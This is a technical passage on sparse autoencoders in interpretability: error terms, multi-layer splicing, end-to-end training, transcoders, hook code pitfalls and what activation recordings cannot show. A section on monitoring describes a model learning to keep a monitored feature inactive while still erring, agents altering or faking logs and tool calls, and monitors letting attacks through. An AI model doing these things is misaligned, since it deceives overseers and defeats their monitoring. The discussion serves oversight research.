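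Replacement has the same problem, since it also removes one feature while keeping others that normally occur with it. Any edit of a single feature risks creating an unusual activation. Smaller edits and random controls like those above help limit this risk. Another simple check is to run the encoder on x′ to see whether the feature is now off and the others are roughly unchanged.

Because of this mismatch, a researcher who edits several layers has to choose between two error terms. An edit at an early layer changes the activation at a later one, so the later layer has an old error term, recorded in the unedited run, and a new one from the edited run. Suppose the activation in the small example is at the later layer, and an earlier edit changes it from (3, 1, 0.5) to (2, 1, 0.25). If the SAE again underestimates the first coordinate by 0.1, the new code is (1.9, 1) and the new error is (0.1,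 0, 0.25).

| Error at the later layer | Activation passed on | Gap | Change from −1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | (2, 1, 0.25) | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Held at the old value | (2, 1, 0.5) | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Recomputing the later layer's error gives the full effect of the early edit. Holding that error fixed gives only the part that passes through the layer's features and blocks the part that passes through its error, which is +1.0 here. Both numbers are valid, but in this case they have opposite signs. In a sparse feature circuit, the blocked part corresponds to edges that end in an error node.

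Recomputing the error term is normally better for studying behaviour, because an SAE at the later layer then has no effect unless someone edits its features, even if an earlier layer was edited. With a fixed error, attaching the later SAE changes the edited run even when its own features are left alone. Fixed errors also stop making sense when the model generates text, because if the early edit changes a word, the errors recorded for the next tokens belong to a different sentence.

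At the edited layer, however, the error has to stay fixed, because recomputing it after the edit would cancel the edit. Marks and colleagues faced this problem when estimating effects from gradients. Their program rebuilds each activation as x̂ + (x − x̂). A small change to a feature alters both copies of x̂, the changes cancel, and the gradient for every feature is zero. They therefore treat x − x̂ as a constant. This would also cut off the gradients for earlier layers, so they add a rule that passes those gradients directly around the SAE. Each error is then constant with respect to the features of its own layer but still responds to changes in earlier layers.

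### Editing several features at once

Researchers often switch off a whole group of features and would like to predict the result from the effect of each. For two features, the interaction is

effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

and it is zero if the later layers respond linearly. The disagreement between the two baselines above is the same kind of quantity, with the error term in the role of the second feature.

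*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures such interactions while holding everything else in the activation fixed, including the error term. For each prompt, it takes the 16 most active features and keeps or removes each at random, in 384 different combinations. It then fits a model that only adds up one number per feature and tests it on combinations left out of the fit. If the later layers were affine (linear plus a constant), this model would explain all of the variation. It left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings tested, although the share was small in many. In all three main models, the unexplained share was higher for recalling facts than for copying or subject–verb agreement.

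The additive model still ranked the combinations well. Across 18 pairs of model and behaviour, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured results, and adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996. Predictions based on switching off features one at a time may be less accurate, because the model's fitted value for a feature averages its effect over many cases in which other features are also missing, while a single ablation measures that effect only when the rest of the activation is intact.

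Additive predictions were much less accurate for steering. The study combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the response on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.59. Adding pair terms improved these figures to 39% and 0.78. Steering adds directions that need not be active on the prompt, so it can move the activation further from anything the later layers normally receive. The size of the edit seems to matter for ablation too. When the study removed only half of each contribution, additive predictions ranked the combinations better in eight of nine settings.

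A better reconstruction does not make combined edits more predictable. In the comparison of six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, unexplained variance was as poor a guide to choosing a combination of edits as it was to errors of sign. The study measured how far the combination ranked highest by the additive model fell short of the best one. This shortfall correlated at only 0.005 to 0.028 with unexplained variance, and at about 0.20 to 0.24 with the direct measure of non-additivity.

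Keeping the error term partly explains this. The features and the error term always sum to x, so even a poor reconstruction leaves the activation unchanged before any edit. A poor reconstruction does limit which parts of the activation a researcher can edit, but how the editable parts interact depends on their directions and on the later layers. This evidence comes from only six SAEs at a single location, and very poor reconstructions might behave differently.

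## Replacing several layers, and training the replacement to preserve the output

To follow a computation through a model, a researcher needs SAEs at several layers. If each SAE writes its reconstruction back, every SAE after the first receives activations that the original model never computed. The drop in performance measured for single layers therefore poorly predicts the total drop, which can be smaller or larger than their sum.

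### When errors meet

Suppose two SAEs sit at different layers, the layers between them pass the activation (3, 1, 0.5) on unchanged, and neither SAE has a feature for the third axis. Writing back the reconstruction at either layer alone moves the gap between "is" and "are" from −1.4 to 0.58, a change of 1.98, so adding the two effects would give 3.96. But when both SAEs write back, the second receives (2.9, 1, 0). If it underestimates the first coordinate by another 0.1, it passes on (2.8, 1, 0), and the gap is 0.56. The joint change is only 1.96 because the first SAE has already removed the third coordinate, so the second can't remove it again.

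Replacing activations at two layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of replacing each alone. The second SAE learned its features from the model's original activations, so an altered input may activate the wrong ones. The layers in between may also amplify the first SAE's error before it reaches the second.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure the net result, which they call overinteraction:

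overinteraction = rise in loss with all layers replaced − sum of the rises with each layer replaced alone

They replaced the residual stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. With ordinary SAEs, overinteraction was strongly negative, especially when few features were active, so adding up the damage to predictions from replacing each layer alone overstated the damage from replacing the layers together. A likely reason is that the replacements repeatedly lose the same information, since activations at one layer predict much of the variance at the next selected layer. A model that already predicts badly also has less room to get worse, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

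Replacing several layers together can still raise the loss severely. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing between four and seven layers in one pass raised it by 1.59 to 2.37 (presumably nats), which multiplies perplexity by about 5 to 11. The SAE for the same model in the nine-model table raised the loss by 0.080, so seven such increases would add up to only 0.56. The layers, texts and SAEs differ, so this comparison is loose, but the joint increase is much larger than one would expect from that table.

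### Residualized SAEs

Ordinary SAEs at successive layers spend many of their features on the same carried-over information. Poduval and colleagues remove it before training. Let x be the activation at one selected layer and y the activation at the next. They fit a matrix A and an offset c that predict y from x as well as possible, and train the later SAE only on the remainder:

r = y − (Ax + c)

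During replacement, the later hook receives an altered activation, ỹ. It subtracts the prediction based on the earlier reconstruction, runs the SAE on what is left, and adds the prediction back:

ŷ = Ax̂ + c + SAE(ỹ − Ax̂ − c)

Suppose the layers in between respond to the first error exactly as A predicts. Then ỹ = Ax̂ + c + r, the subtraction leaves r, and the second SAE receives the same input as it would without the earlier replacement. The first error is still present in ŷ, which contains Ax̂ instead of Ax.

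In Gemma 2 9B, this roughly halved the rise in loss, to between 0.74 and 1.09, which still doubled or tripled perplexity. In Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs did better than ordinary ones with 160 or 320 active features per layer, but worse with very few. Overinteraction moved much closer to zero with 80 or more active features. This makes the combined rise in loss easier to predict from the single-layer rises, though it may still be large.

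Poduval and colleagues also tested teacher forcing, in which every SAE receives the activation from an untouched run. The loss in Gemma then rose by only 0.026 to 0.058. Most of the damage in the realistic setting therefore comes from errors that one layer passes to the next, probably because the layers in between respond in nonlinear ways that A can't predict.

The teacher-forced result is easy to overrate, though, because a hook that overwrites the whole residual stream at every token also erases whatever earlier hooks changed. Under teacher forcing, only the last hook's output therefore affects the predictions. With residualized SAEs, that output includes a prediction carried over from earlier layers, so it contains more information than the last SAE's own active features could supply, whereas an ordinary SAE has to fit everything into its own features.

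Variance explained was again a misleading guide to loss. In Pythia, residualized SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance and ordinary SAEs explained 82.3–90.2%, but the residualized SAEs had lower loss under teacher forcing at every number of active features tested.

### Training on the output

Another way to reduce the damage is to train the SAE against it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, run the rest of the model on the reconstruction during training and penalize the change in its predictions:

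L = KL(q, p) + φ Σ |z_i|

Here p is the model's prediction without the write-back, q is its prediction with it, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stay fixed. This loss omits the usual squared error ‖x − x̂‖², so it doesn't directly penalize differences between x̂ and x.

They compared three SAEs for GPT-2 small that raise the loss by similar amounts. The third is a variant explained below.

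| SAE | Active features per token | Features ever active | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both types of end-to-end SAE raised the loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by ordinary SAEs. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

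However, the spliced model may compute the same output in a different way. In the small example, writing back (−7, 1, 0) gives a gap of 0.2 · (−7) = −1.4, the same as in the original run. If "is" and "are" are the only candidates, the KL divergence is zero, even though the reconstruction is far from the original activation (3, 1, 0.5). In the original run, the third coordinate favoured "are" and the first favoured "is". In the spliced run, the first coordinate produces the whole preference for "are", so a researcher who studied only this run would be wrong about what caused the original model's preference.

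Braun and colleagues raised this concern themselves and found signs of it. With the plain end-to-end SAE, activations at later layers were much further from the original ones than with an ordinary SAE. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce nearly the same predictions. The variant therefore adds a penalty for leaving the original route:

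β / (L − ℓ) · Σ_k ‖x̂_k − x_k‖²

The SAE sits at layer ℓ, L is now the number of layers, not the loss, and x_k and x̂_k are the activations at a later layer k in the original and spliced runs. In the last layers, these SAEs had almost the same errors as ordinary SAEs, and training from different random initializations produced similar features.

Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end features also have more influence on the output. They pushed activations in GPT-2 small along feature directions from all three types of SAE, choosing features that were inactive on the text. When each SAE had about 30 active features per token, the plain end-to-end features changed the predictions least. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features spread more evenly over all directions, including those that matter little to later layers. They caution that comparing SAEs with the same number of active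 features may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs need fewer features for the same loss.

They also found that moving along an end-to-end SAE's error direction left KL low up to a distance of about 50, after which KL rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So these SAEs can make large errors that barely affect the predictions, but only up to a limit, and an edit on top of such an error could exceed it.

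### A short fine-tune

Later work found that most of the benefit doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an ordinary SAE and switches to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens, in the main comparison 5% of the total:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The program resets α for every batch so that the two terms are the same size. This reduced the rise in loss from splicing by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, but did worse with 20.

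A low-rank adapter of rank 2, which is a very restricted correction to the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of the improvement. Other small corrections, applied after the SAE, also helped, but added little once the SAE had been fine-tuned. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an easily correctable source of error. This is plausible if a few sensitive directions cause much of the damage. But at least half of the rise in loss remains after fine-tuning, so a simple correction cannot make write-back neutral.

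Lower loss also didn't reliably produce better features. SAEBench tests, among other things, whether editing features can change one fact about a city without changing others. Full end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than ordinary SAEs on several of its tests, despite their lower loss, and fine-tuning gave mixed results. Karvonen points out that the tests favour neatly separated features, while the model's own representations may be more entangled. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that end-to-end features describe the model badly.

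*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the SAE fixed and adjusts the model's weights so that the model works better with the reconstruction. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better in Karvonen's comparison. Adapting the model is also unsuitable for observing the original model, because the observed run then differs from the original in its weights as well as its activations.

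Any SAE trained on KL needs further checks, because a low KL shows mainly that training succeeded. One check is to compare activations at later layers, unless the SAE was also trained to match those. Another is to make the same edit in the original and spliced models and compare the effects.

### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE replaces an activation with a reconstruction, but it doesn't show how the model computes the next activation. The feed-forward part of a layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinearity to each, and combines them into an output. An SAE feature usually involves very many neurons, so its effect through this step is hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as an alternative. A transcoder replaces the feed-forward computation itself, predicting the output from the input using a wider set of features,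 few of which are active.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

where a_ℓ′ holds the feature values at layer ℓ′ and W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) contains the directions they write to layer ℓ. Substituting these predictions for all the feed-forward outputs gives the replacement model. Attention runs as usual, but on a residual stream that now contains the transcoder's errors, which can build up from layer to layer as with several SAEs.

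With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts, so a researcher running the replacement would see a different answer on the other half. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, to leave out uninteresting predictions, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the denominators rescale activations before each part of a layer. At every token and layer, the replacement model also adds an error node equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's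 prediction. All activations and outputs then match the original exactly on that prompt.

As with the error-preserving edit, the output matches the original model's by construction, but how much of the explanation depends on the error nodes varies. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens through features, and the rest started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the input.

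Freezing the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction "Sally", but not why attention selected that token, which is the interesting part.

### Whether the mechanisms match

The local replacement can match the original model on one unchanged run without working in the same way. To test whether it does work in the same way, Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, then compared this with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are much better than guesswork at predicting which connections matter.

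A stricter test is to make corresponding changes in both models and compare the downstream effects. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders didn't help, and they made the size of the response even less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause much of the error in size.

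The training objective can also favour a wrong mechanism. Suppose one layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the next checks whether both are true. If each letter is 0 or 1, both are true for four of the sixteen possible inputs. A cross-layer transcoder can have one early feature for each of those four inputs, with each feature writing the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder can then reproduce every output while leaving out the second layer's check.

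The sparsity penalty encourages this, because it depends on the length of all the directions a feature writes, joined into one long vector. Two writes of length 1 from a single feature give a joined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features have a total length of 2. (The actual penalty also flattens off for large values, which again favours using fewer features.)

Something similar may happen in real models. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this to a much shorter path. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this shorter explanation is unfaithful if the original model contains the longer chain. The per-layer transcoders are approximations too, so we can't tell from their graph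 which explanation is right.

### A usable model or a second model

Some researchers regard a close replacement as a good model of the original. Braun and colleagues argue that an explanation should account for as much of a network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for this directly. Poduval and colleagues found that their features gave lower loss despite explaining less variance, and they take this as a sign that the features capture what the model uses. Replacement models have also been productive. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues could usually confirm the effects they expected. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked together to replicate and extend this approach.

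The opposing view is that the replacement is a second model, so an explanation of it must be shown to apply to the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that learned features only approximate the model and leave error terms that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues likewise write that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function, which would show on unfamiliar inputs. They also describe their confirmations as coarse, since they usually changed several features at once and reported the layer with the largest effect.

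How much this matters depends on the use. If a graph indicates that one feature promotes a certain word, the researcher can test this in the original model, and a mistake leads to one failed experiment. The case for the first view is strong here, but much weaker for claims that a model does *not* use some piece of information, because a replacement that has lost the information will seem to confirm them. Unusual inputs are also a problem. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

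### Circuits made of neurons

A researcher can avoid reconstruction by using the model's own neurons as the units of explanation. Together, the neurons give the feed-forward output exactly, so there is no error term. The usual objection is that a circuit would need too many neurons, and Marks and colleagues' neuron circuits were much larger than their feature circuits.

Arora and colleagues attribute such large numbers partly to the choice of coordinates. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the feed-forward part's output, where the model has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron values just before this mixing, the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role.

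Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap to SAE features by scoring neurons with RelP, the method Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used on SAE circuits. RelP simplifies the nonlinearities while calculating the scores, but they tested the resulting circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's performance on the task. Circuits of SAE features were about equally small, but they could also include error nodes, so comparing the number of nodes favoured the SAEs, if anything.

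Subject–verb agreement is a narrow test, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per sentence type, all built from templates. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by adjusting those neurons.

Small circuits are useful only if someone can interpret their units. In Ameisen and colleagues' automated tests, transcoder features were considerably easier to interpret than neurons, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activity. The neuron circuits also cover only the feed-forward parts, so attention still has to be explained separately. Testing a circuit also changes the model's run, although reading neuron values does not. To show that 200 neurons are enough, Arora and colleagues set all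 the others to their average values, so the later layers again received something other than what the model computed.

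## Recording activations without changing the run, and what recording cannot show

Reading neuron values doesn't change a run. Neither does reading SAE features, as long as the SAE works on a copy of the activations and its output never reaches the model. The code for replacing activations differs by only a few lines, and several ways of accidentally writing to the model produce no error message.

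### Two hooks

The two functions below, in simplified Python, can attach to the same layer, whose output is x.

```
def record(layer, inputs, x):
    saved.append(x.detach().clone())
    # returns nothing: the next layer receives x

def replace(layer, inputs, x):
    z = sae.encode(x)
    return sae.decode(z)    # the next layer receives x_hat
```

In the first function, `clone` copies x into separate memory, and `detach` disconnects the copy from PyTorch's gradient tracking. After the pass, the program computes the features with `sae.encode(saved[0])`.

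A recording program can also run the decoder on the features z without changing the run, because the reconstruction is not written back into the model. This gives the error term e, which is lost if the program stores only z to save space. Storing the length of e with each z adds only one number per token and at least shows where the SAE reconstructed the activation badly.

Layers in real models often return several values, with x as the first. *Sparsify Hooks*, a short 2025 script by luciaquirke, unpacks these values in both its recording and replacing hooks, and the replacing hook returns the reconstruction along with the other values. The recording hook keeps only the latest pass, so during generation each new token overwrites the previous record. This loses most of the recording but doesn't change the run.

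### Accidental writes

Older versions of PyTorch didn't allow forward hooks to return a value. The forum thread *Modify output forward hooks* quotes source code that raises an error when one does. PyTorch now accepts returned values, so returning one by mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose a researcher writes the recording hook as a one-line function that stores the activation x with Python's `setdefault`. This method returns the value already stored under the same name, or x if there is none. On the first text, the hook returns x, so nothing changes. On the second text, it returns the activation from the first, which the model then uses in place of its own. If both texts have the same number of tokens, there may be no error message.

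A hook that returns nothing can still change the model's activations through shared memory. `detach` doesn't copy the numbers, so without `clone` the recording and the model's activation share the same memory. The sample code in SAELens uses `detach` alone, and luciaquirke's script stores the output as is. Both are safe only if nothing modifies that memory while it is still in use. In an example from the forum thread *Confusion about using .clone*, two small networks take the same activation as input. The first sets the activation's negative numbers to zero in place, so the second receives the altered version.

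If a recorded activation shares memory with the model's own, a later part of the model can modify that memory, which makes the recording wrong but leaves the run intact. The researcher's code can also modify it during the pass, which changes the run. For example, some SAEs expect activations with the mean subtracted. Inside the hook, `x -= mean` changes the model's own activation, whereas `x = x - mean` creates a new vector. With a mean of (1, 1, 0), the in-place version would turn (3, 1, 0.5) into (2, 0, 0.5) and move the gap between "is" and "are" from −1.4 to −1.6. Cloning the activation before storing or modifying it prevents both problems.

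Hooks can also stay attached after an experiment ends, because PyTorch keeps each one in place until the program calls `remove` on the handle it received when attaching the hook. The reference page *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* for TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, describes a typical accident in which someone finds a bug in a hook and attaches a corrected version, but the broken one keeps running. luciaquirke's script guards against this by removing its hooks in a block that Python executes even if the experiment crashes.

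A hook that replaces activations is especially misleading if it is left attached during the baseline run of a check for interference. Both runs then use x̂, so their predictions agree and the write-back seems to have no effect.

What a recorder stores also depends on the order of hooks. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, hooks run in the order the program attached them, unless the program puts one first. A recorder attached before a replacing hook stores x, although later layers receive x̂. In plain PyTorch, a hook attached to all layers at once runs before any hook attached to a particular layer, so a recorder attached to all layers always misses replacements that layer-specific hooks make at the same layer.

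### What the libraries do by default

Four tools cover much of this work. PyTorch provides the basic hooks, TransformerLens adds named positions and automatic clean-up, and SAELens attaches SAEs to TransformerLens models. The nnsight library lets researchers write ordinary Python inside a block and runs it alongside the forward pass.

| Tool | Reads only | Changes the run | Lasts beyond one run |
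|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | A hook that returns nothing | Any value a hook returns | Every hook, until removal |
| TransformerLens | `run_with_cache` | Any tensor a hook returns | Hooks from `add_hook` |
| SAELens | A recording hook, then `encode` | `run_with_saes`, `add_sae` | An SAE from `add_sae`, until `reset_saes` |
| nnsight | `.output` with `.save()` | Assigning to `.output` or editing it in place | Edits from `edit` |

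TransformerLens' `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` remove their hooks at the end of the run by default. The main exception is recording gradients, which PyTorch computes in a backward pass after the forward pass, so a researcher has to turn off automatic removal and remove the hooks by hand. Even then, an ordinary reset doesn't remove hooks marked as permanent.

SAELens includes the error term only if the user sets `use_error_term`. The other three tools treat an SAE like any other code, so the user has to add e or use the short form of the error-preserving edit.

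Sample code can have the same problem. SAELens' guide includes an nnsight example that switches off the ten strongest features at each token, decodes the result and writes it over the layer's output. Using it to measure the effect of those features also removes the error term. In luciaquirke's script, the function that measures reconstruction error splices in the SAE as it runs. With SAEs at several layers, every error after the first is therefore measured on activations that earlier SAEs have altered. A recorder could calculate reconstruction errors from copies of the activations without changing the run.

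A recording can also leave the model alone but give the SAE the wrong activations. By default, TransformerLens processes a model when loading it, which alters the activations. SAELens' guide recommends loading without this step, because most SAEs were trained on unprocessed activations and may fail on processed ones.

### Replaying a transcript

A researcher can also let the model finish its text with nothing attached, then record the activations by running the transcript through the model again in a single forward pass. In the usual text-generating transformer, an activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so this pass recomputes every activation from the original run, up to rounding.

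The text already exists before a replay starts, so nothing in the replay can change it. A faulty hook can still spoil the recordings from later layers, but the researcher can fix it and run the replay again. A replay can also stop at the layer of interest, whereas a live run has to go through all the layers to generate the next token. *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide to nnterp (a library built on nnsight), says that stopping early is often two to five times faster.

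Live recording is also difficult in practice with large models. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, recording activations for 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take about a year. Goodfire instead used an inference server, a program that runs models at high speed across many processors, but the optimizations that make such servers fast prevented it from simply attaching a hook to save the activations. Some servers now support recording directly. For example, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a feature that saves the activations of chosen layers during inference.

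A replay reproduces the original activations only if it uses the same tokens. The saved text isn't always enough, because the same text can split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer later turns it into a single token. The replay also needs any instructions that preceded the text, the same weights and numerical precision, and any edits that were active during the original run.

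Even then, the numbers may differ slightly. A program that processes a whole transcript at once can add the same numbers in a different order from one that generates a token at a time, so the results can round differently. This should hardly matter for averages over many tokens, but it can matter for a single token, because an SAE that keeps the 64 largest entries may swap one feature for another when the 64th and 65th are nearly tied. If a claim depends on whether a borderline feature was active at one token, a live recording is better evidence.

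### Readings that trigger actions

Stopping a harmful answer before the user sees it requires reading activations during the live run, because a replay comes too late. The system then behaves differently because of that reading, even if the hook itself is read-only.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) divides such systems into an observer, which estimates something from measurements; a controller, which uses the estimate to choose an action; and the intervention itself. A recording hook with an SAE is an observer. It does not change the forward pass, but what happens afterwards depends on the controller.

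Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and a certain feature is active in 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The system discards every answer in which the feature is active and has the model try again until it isn't. Among the answers that reach the user, the share of wrong ones is then

0.1 · 0.4 / (0.1 · 0.4 + 0.9 · 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The error rate in the delivered answers has more than halved, even though no forward pass ran on altered activations. A researcher who studied only those answers would underestimate the model's own error rate. Training on the readings would extend the effect to the model itself, because it changes the weights. The model might also learn to keep the feature inactive while still making the same mistakes, which would make later readings less useful.

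The recording can also become an input, because an agent with access to the computer it runs on might find the log and read or alter it. Erramilli therefore wants each evaluation to specify who could alter, omit, delay or fake the measurements. He refers to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents faked some tool calls.

An accurate reading doesn't guarantee a good action either. In one of Erramilli's tests, an observer perfectly separated policy violations from permitted requests but used its limited intervention budget poorly, because it didn't account for how much harm each violation would cause. In another, on coding tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a monitor that read 127 SAE features let more attacks through than one that read all 3,584 numbers of the activation. The SAE had about 115 active features instead of the reported 240, so it may not have been working as intended.

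When the controller edits activations, errors in the reading can also carry over into the edits. Suppose it pushes an activation until the reading reaches 1. The reading starts at 0 although the true value is 0.2, and each push moves the true value 1.5 times as far as the reading. When the reading reaches 1 and the controller stops, the true value is 1.7. Erramilli derives a formula for this final error in the linear case. In small transformers trained for the purpose, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual errors, even though the layers after the edit were noticeably nonlinear.

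### Active is not the same as used

In the small example, a recording lists two active features, but the second has no influence on the choice between "is" and "are". The error term determines that choice, and it isn't on the list.

In an example this simple, we can calculate each part's contribution without writing anything back. For a real model, gradients only estimate these contributions, and Guo and colleagues had to ablate features to find out how accurate their estimate was.

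According to *what is the functional role of sae errors*, error terms account for a non-trivial share of the causal influence in graphs of model computations, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. A list of features is therefore likely to be least complete on those prompts, which are the ones a researcher most needs to explain.

### SAEs with random parts

The features on the list may not be the ones the model uses either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial activations with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, summed about 20 of them to make each activation, and trained SAEs with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance,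 but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common.

These artificial activations are more crowded than real ones, with one active feature for every five dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the same study's SAEs for that model had between 80 and 320 active features. Recovery might therefore be easier in a real model, but no one knows a real model's true features.

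For Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones and got close scores. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, another froze the encoder's, and a third let each decoder direction turn by at most 37° from its random start.

| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
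| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because it still allows a lot of learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can turn 37° towards it and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6. The results from the two baselines with completely frozen parts are harder to dismiss, though the rest of the SAE could still adapt to the frozen parts.

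The result shows that a feature can have a sensible label and fire on the right texts even if much of its SAE is random. Neither property therefore shows that the model itself computes with that feature, although people often infer this from recordings. The last row of the table also applies to interventions. A successful edit shows that changing the activation in this way changes the output, but many different directions may work about equally well.

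### Readable patterns in latent reasoning

Evidence that readable patterns can be irrelevant also comes from outside SAE research. Latent reasoning models feed an internal vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input instead of writing out their intermediate steps. Earlier studies found that one such model, Coconut, seemed to search through a graph in its latent thoughts, starting with several possible next nodes and giving increasing probability to the right one.

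Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced this pattern in a version of Coconut built on GPT-2 small. They also found it in a control trained on the same schedule but with learned placeholder tokens in place of the vectors fed back. The pattern therefore can't be evidence that feeding the vectors back produces the search.

Next they removed the latent thoughts. Coconut's accuracy on the graph task barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model didn't need the thoughts in which the search was visible. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, although the researchers found no sign of an orderly sequence of intermediate results there. In a variant with a shuffled training schedule, removing the thoughts raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%.

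The small change on the graph task doesn't prove that the thoughts had no influence when they were present, because the model could have fallen back on another route. Aswal and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer. On the graph task, copying the thoughts did not restore the first prompt's answer at all, but copying activations from the prompt itself restored it strongly. This makes it more likely that the visible search was a by-product. The models are small and latent thoughts aren't SAE features, so these numbers don't carry over to SAE recordings. Still, someone who had only read the activations could not have told the two tasks apart.

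### Predicting a mistake and causing it

The most direct test with SAEs concerns wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recorded features on eight datasets in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the answer order and question format to produce almost 1.5 million prompts. The features contained signals that predicted whether the model would answer wrongly and how uncertain it was.

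Some features could have predicted mistakes only because they responded to the letter of the correct answer, the format, the order of the options or the topic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each feature on all four and excluded those that ranked in the top fifth on any. They selected 55 of the remaining features and changed them one at a time, using the error-preserving form of the edit. They measured the margin, which is the score of the correct letter minus the highest score of any wrong letter.

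Editing features selected from the question and the answer options moved the margin more than editing randomly chosen active features, and it corrected more wrong answers. But the answer rarely changed, and an edit that helped the correct answer in one format could hurt it in another, or when the same options came in a different order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context and aren't the mechanism behind the mistakes.

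They also adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, which selects features at the last token of the prompt. Its features predicted mistakes and moved the margin further, but didn't correct significantly more answers, and 95.5% of the features failed the check for the four influences. If the four scores were independent, about 59% of all features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail by landing in the top fifth on at least one score. HalluSAE's failure rate is still clearly higher than that, but by less than the raw percentage suggests.

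The instability matters less for monitoring than for explanation. We can use a feature that reliably accompanies mistakes to choose which answers a person should check, whatever causes the mistakes, as long as the feature still predicts them in the formats users choose.

### Which claims need a write

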